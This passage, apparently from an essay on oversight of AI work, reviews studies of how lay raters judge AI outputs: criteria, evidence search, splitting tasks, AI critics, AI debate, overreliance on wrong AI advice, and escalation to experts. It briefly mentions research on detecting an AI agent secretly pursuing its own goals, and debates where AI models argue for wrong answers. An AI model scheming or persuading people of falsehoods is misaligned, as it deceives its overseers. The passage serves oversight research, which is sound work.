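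Poor criteria can also mislead capable raters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people with experience evaluating language technology chose the better of two outputs for 100 items. They were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% with criteria written by an AI model. The test had no condition without criteria, so we can't tell whether the human-written criteria helped or the AI-written ones did harm.

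Lay raters seem to do best when a criterion names something they can see and comes with examples. The crowd workers who judged gallbladder surgery had a tutorial and a specific question, and their scores for the critical view of safety followed the surgeons' closely. A criterion such as "shows empathy" leaves far more to interpretation. A company could have a few employees try its criteria on two or three old reports and explain their verdicts, which would expose misreadings before they affected real decisions.

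### Searching for evidence

Raters who are given a criterion may still not check it. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested whether lay raters judge news better when they have to look for evidence. They used articles from the two earlier studies that had reached very different conclusions about crowds and fact-checkers. Mechanical Turk workers rated how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7. One group just opened the article. Another had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found. A third reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted.

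Each group supplied 54 ratings per article, with equal numbers from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists, who also had to search, rated the same articles. Resnick and colleagues then calculated how many lay ratings had to be averaged to predict one journalist's rating as accurately as other journalists' ratings did.

| | Opened the article | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
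|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |
| Intraclass correlation among lay raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

About seven raters who searched could match two journalists, while even 54 who only opened the article could not. The errors shared by raters who didn't search must therefore have been considerable, and searching reduced these as well as noise.

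The people who reviewed links agreed with each other most, but large panels of them predicted the journalists' ratings less well than large panels of searchers did. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the link reviewers made correlated errors because they looked at the same few links. A company that gives all its employees the same background article on the Portuguese market could have the same problem.

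The advantage of searching may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to open the article, so the searchers may have been more conscientious. The journalists did the same searching task, which could also have brought the two groups' judgments closer together. The workers searched at least three weeks after the newest articles came out, so the result doesn't show how well searching works on the day a story breaks.

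Searching can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from an AI model and could check them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Perhaps people who have already seen an answer search for support and stop when they find some. An employee who looks up the market-size figure will find a page with that number, and may feel reassured without noticing the word "Iberia" in the heading.

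### Splitting the work into parts

Checking one number against one source is much easier than checking a twelve-page report. Suppose the company splits the report into 20 factual claims and gives each to a lay rater along with its source, and the rater catches 80% of false claims and passes 95% of true ones. The same person would do much worse with the whole report.

Raters wrongly reject 5% of true claims, so with one rater per claim, a perfect report would pass all 20 checks only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If three independent raters vote on each claim, a true claim passes 99.3% of the time and a perfect report passes 86% of the time. The vote also catches 90% of false claims. Majority voting works well because the raters are usually right about both true and false claims. Using three raters per claim takes 60 short judgments per report.

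Other parts are harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when you split up a fuzzy task, some of the parts will be fuzzy too. Their example comes from research on whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about this agent. Experts may disagree about that, yet most existing proposals for splitting up such work assume that one person can answer each question correctly. A mistake about the experiment also undermines every safety assessment that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful if the fuzzy parts are easier to judge than the whole.

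*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the evidence for training AI by rewarding each step of its work comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where people can often say whether a single step is right. Steps in open-ended work often have no right answer.

Splitting also hides faults in how the parts fit together. Suppose the bicycle report multiplies the market size by the company's expected share of sales. The market size matches a source about Iberia, and the share matches a source about Portugal. Two raters each approve one number, and neither sees that the numbers cover different regions. The professionals who reviewed an analysis with planted flaws had trouble with this kind of fault even with the whole document in front of them.

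Raters who each see only part of the report can't tell whether the AI left something out of it. So the company still needs someone to check the whole report against a list of what it should contain, preferably one written before anyone saw the report.

### Criticism from an AI system

Another AI model could help search for faults and leave the rater to decide whether its objections are right. OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries in 2022 (Saunders and colleagues, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*), and in 2024 the company presented CriticGPT, which criticises code. The researchers hoped people would find it easier to judge an objection than to think of one.

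AI models can now produce good objections to work on vaguely specified tasks. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), people and AI systems criticised the designs of behavioural experiments, and four of the paper's authors scored the critiques from 0 to 3 for validity and importance. Critiques from an AI system that first simulated the experiment averaged 2.44, those from an AI system without simulations 2.31, and those from people 1.53. The raters needed several rounds of practice before they agreed on what made a good critique. Lay raters would presumably find the critiques at least as hard to judge.

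Even experts sometimes accept objections they can't evaluate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from journals in the *Nature* family. One accepted a criticism as reasonable while admitting to being "not an expert in this analysis procedure". *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a related pattern when researchers judged the relevance of long AI-written answers. If an AI judge disagreed with them, they could keep their verdict, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. They kept their verdict 15% to 17% of the time, whether or not the question was close to their specialty. But they switched to the AI's verdict more often on questions outside their specialty, while on questions close to it they mostly called the difference subjective.

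A lay rater who reads an AI's objection may just be letting another AI decide. The objection is most useful if the rater can test it, as with the AI judge's remark about meiosis in the teaching video.

Software can also help people find faults on their own. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a tool that visualizes many AI-written explanations so that users can look for problems in the explanations and in the automatic scores meant to measure their quality. In a short controlled test, participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. However, it is meant for researchers and practitioners, and a company with a single report would have no others to compare it with.

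### Debate between AI systems

A single critic may be wrong, and the rater may not notice. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system has a reason to point out the first one's errors. Two systems, often copies of the same model, receive opposite answers to defend. In each round both write an argument, and each can attack the other's argument in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the answer that seems right. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

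*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested AI debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The AI debaters could read the story but the human judges couldn't. Each debate had three rounds of up to 150 words per side, and software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

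Two later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). By design, about half of these judges started with a false belief about the topic.

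In all three experiments, the researchers also tested a single AI adviser and had it argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| | Without or before debate | After debate | Without or before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

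Debate helped in all three experiments, but the one with verified quotations produced by far the best final result. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story. When judges still chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

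The 16-point gain in the newest result is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges started below the 50% they would get by guessing. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people saw a debate and about 80 had an adviser, so the nine-point difference in the two groups' final accuracy could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' answers. A vote among judges who had read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, barely more often than individual judges (61.3%). If their errors had been independent, a majority of just three judges would have been right about 67% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the vote's accuracy to 65.3%, but having the judges discuss the question didn't help. Debate apparently made the typical judge more accurate, but the judges still shared many of the same mistakes.

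In the experiment with stories, AI judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive debate arguments, and less accurate when they selected more persuasive advice from a single adviser. Training a model to win debates may therefore be safer than training it to convince raters without an opponent. But the researchers only selected among arguments and didn't train the models to win.

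All three experiments used questions with a single right answer. A debate about the market report would be messier. The debater who calls the report unfinished could name the two missing competitors and link to their price lists, and the employees could check both links. The other debater could reply that a short overview doesn't need every competitor. To choose between them, the employees would have to decide what the manager wanted, which neither debater knows. The debate could still help by showing the employees that they need to ask her.

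### When the AI's help is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives the clearest warning about AI help. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was almost always a mistake.

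In four of the experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared beside the question, as AI summaries do in search engines. Some participants in that experiment also earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. The table shows the outcomes, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
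|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI advice, paid for accuracy | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, paid for accuracy | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The AI's advice turned most of the "I don't know" answers into wrong ones and replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own. Across the three experiments that recorded accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

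Wrong advice harms a panel more than a drop in individual accuracy alone would, because five people who have read the same wrong advice will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote can't correct it. They will also be confident, and none of them will say that the question needs an expert.

Payment made people ask the AI less often and ignore more of its bad advice. Larger payments might do more, but participants in these experiments had at most 60 cents at stake. The questions were also unusual because the AI got nearly all of them wrong, and few companies would use a model with that error rate. Some newer models answered several of the film questions correctly. Nobody has tested how readily people say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

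How much harm AI help does depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the experiment on COVID-19 claims gives enough detail to estimate the effect. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, 75% of judges changed to the right answer. Combined with the figures for advisers who agreed with the judge, these results imply that judges would end up right about 84% of the time with an adviser that was always right and 38% of the time with one that was always wrong.

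An adviser that is right 70% of the time would therefore do about as well as the debates did, and a more accurate one would do better. This is only a rough estimate, because an AI arguing for its own answer may argue differently from one told to defend a wrong answer. Still, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for judging debate.

Recchia and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which people know that the AI is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. People who could only talk to the model got 69% right, and people who first read its arguments for both answers got 73%. Both groups would have done at least as well by always accepting the model's answer.

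Raters are there to catch the AI's errors, and a rater who always accepts its answer catches none. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. This benefit doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because most of the model's answers were right and seeing both arguments also made people trust it less. The experiment used a model from 2023, and people may find it harder to spot flaws in newer models' arguments.

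Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the original sandwiching experiment, in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working when the AI knows everything the rater knows.

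A company that wants to use AI help could first ask its employees for a verdict or an "I don't know", then show them the AI's opinion, ask again, and keep both answers. If four of them change from "I don't know" to "accept", the company knows that their approval came from the AI.

### Sending some of the work to experts

The company can use both lay raters and experts. Facebook tried this with Community Review, which Resnick and colleagues describe as a system where crowd workers picked out possible misinformation for fact-checkers to judge. If the crowd picks out the right cases, the fact-checkers spend their time where it is most needed.

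Whether this saves money depends on the prices. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for each lay rating that involved research. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with a master's degree or doctorate earned $15 for five essays, or $3 each, plus a chance of a bonus. At those prices, one grader costs less than five lay raters. But these graders didn't need a degree in the subject of the essays, so many may have been lay raters too. A market analyst who traces figures to their sources will charge more, so I assume $30 per report.

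Suppose a company has 1,000 reports, of which 200 are faulty. In 100 of these, the fault is fairly visible, and each lay rater has a 60% chance of objecting. In the other 100, the market-size figure covers the wrong area but looks right to almost everybody, so the chance is only 2%. Each rater also has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound report. Five raters judge every report independently, and the analyst is always right.

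| Plan | Analyst's checks | Total cost | Faulty reports found (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority only | 0 | $5,000 | 68 |
| Analyst checks every split vote | 282 | $13,460 | 109 |
| Analyst also checks 100 random reports that all five approved | 382 | $16,460 | 121 |
| One lay rater also checks the source of the market-size figure in the other approved reports | 471 | $19,740 | 184 |
| Analyst checks everything | 1,000 | $30,000 | 200 |

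Sending split votes to the analyst catches nearly all the visible faults. It misses about 90 of the 100 hidden ones, because all five raters approve such a report with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. After paying for 282 expert checks, the company would have 710 unanimously approved reports, and 13% of them would be faulty.

Asking raters how confident they are is unlikely to solve this. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, a quarter were still wrong. Confidence was a better guide in Khan and colleagues' study, where judgments made with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 94% of the time.

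The random sample is useful mainly because it shows the company that unanimous approval can't be trusted, and why. It costs $3,000 and finds only about 13 more faulty reports. But if all 13 have the same fault, the company can turn that fault into a checkable question. In the table, one employee opens the source of the market-size figure in each of the 610 approved reports that the analyst hasn't seen, at $1 per report. Assuming this catches 80% of the wrong figures and wrongly flags 5% of sound reports, it finds 62 more faulty reports for about $3,300, including the analyst's checks of the flagged reports.

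The saving would be smaller if the hidden faults had many causes, since each cause would need its own question. If the analyst charged less than about $7 per report, having her check every report would cost less than running the panel and sending her the reports on which it split.

A sample of 100 can also miss a rarer problem. If 2% of the approved reports were faulty, the sample would contain none of them about 13% of the time. After a clean sample, the company could only be fairly confident that no more than 3% were faulty, or about 21 of the 710.
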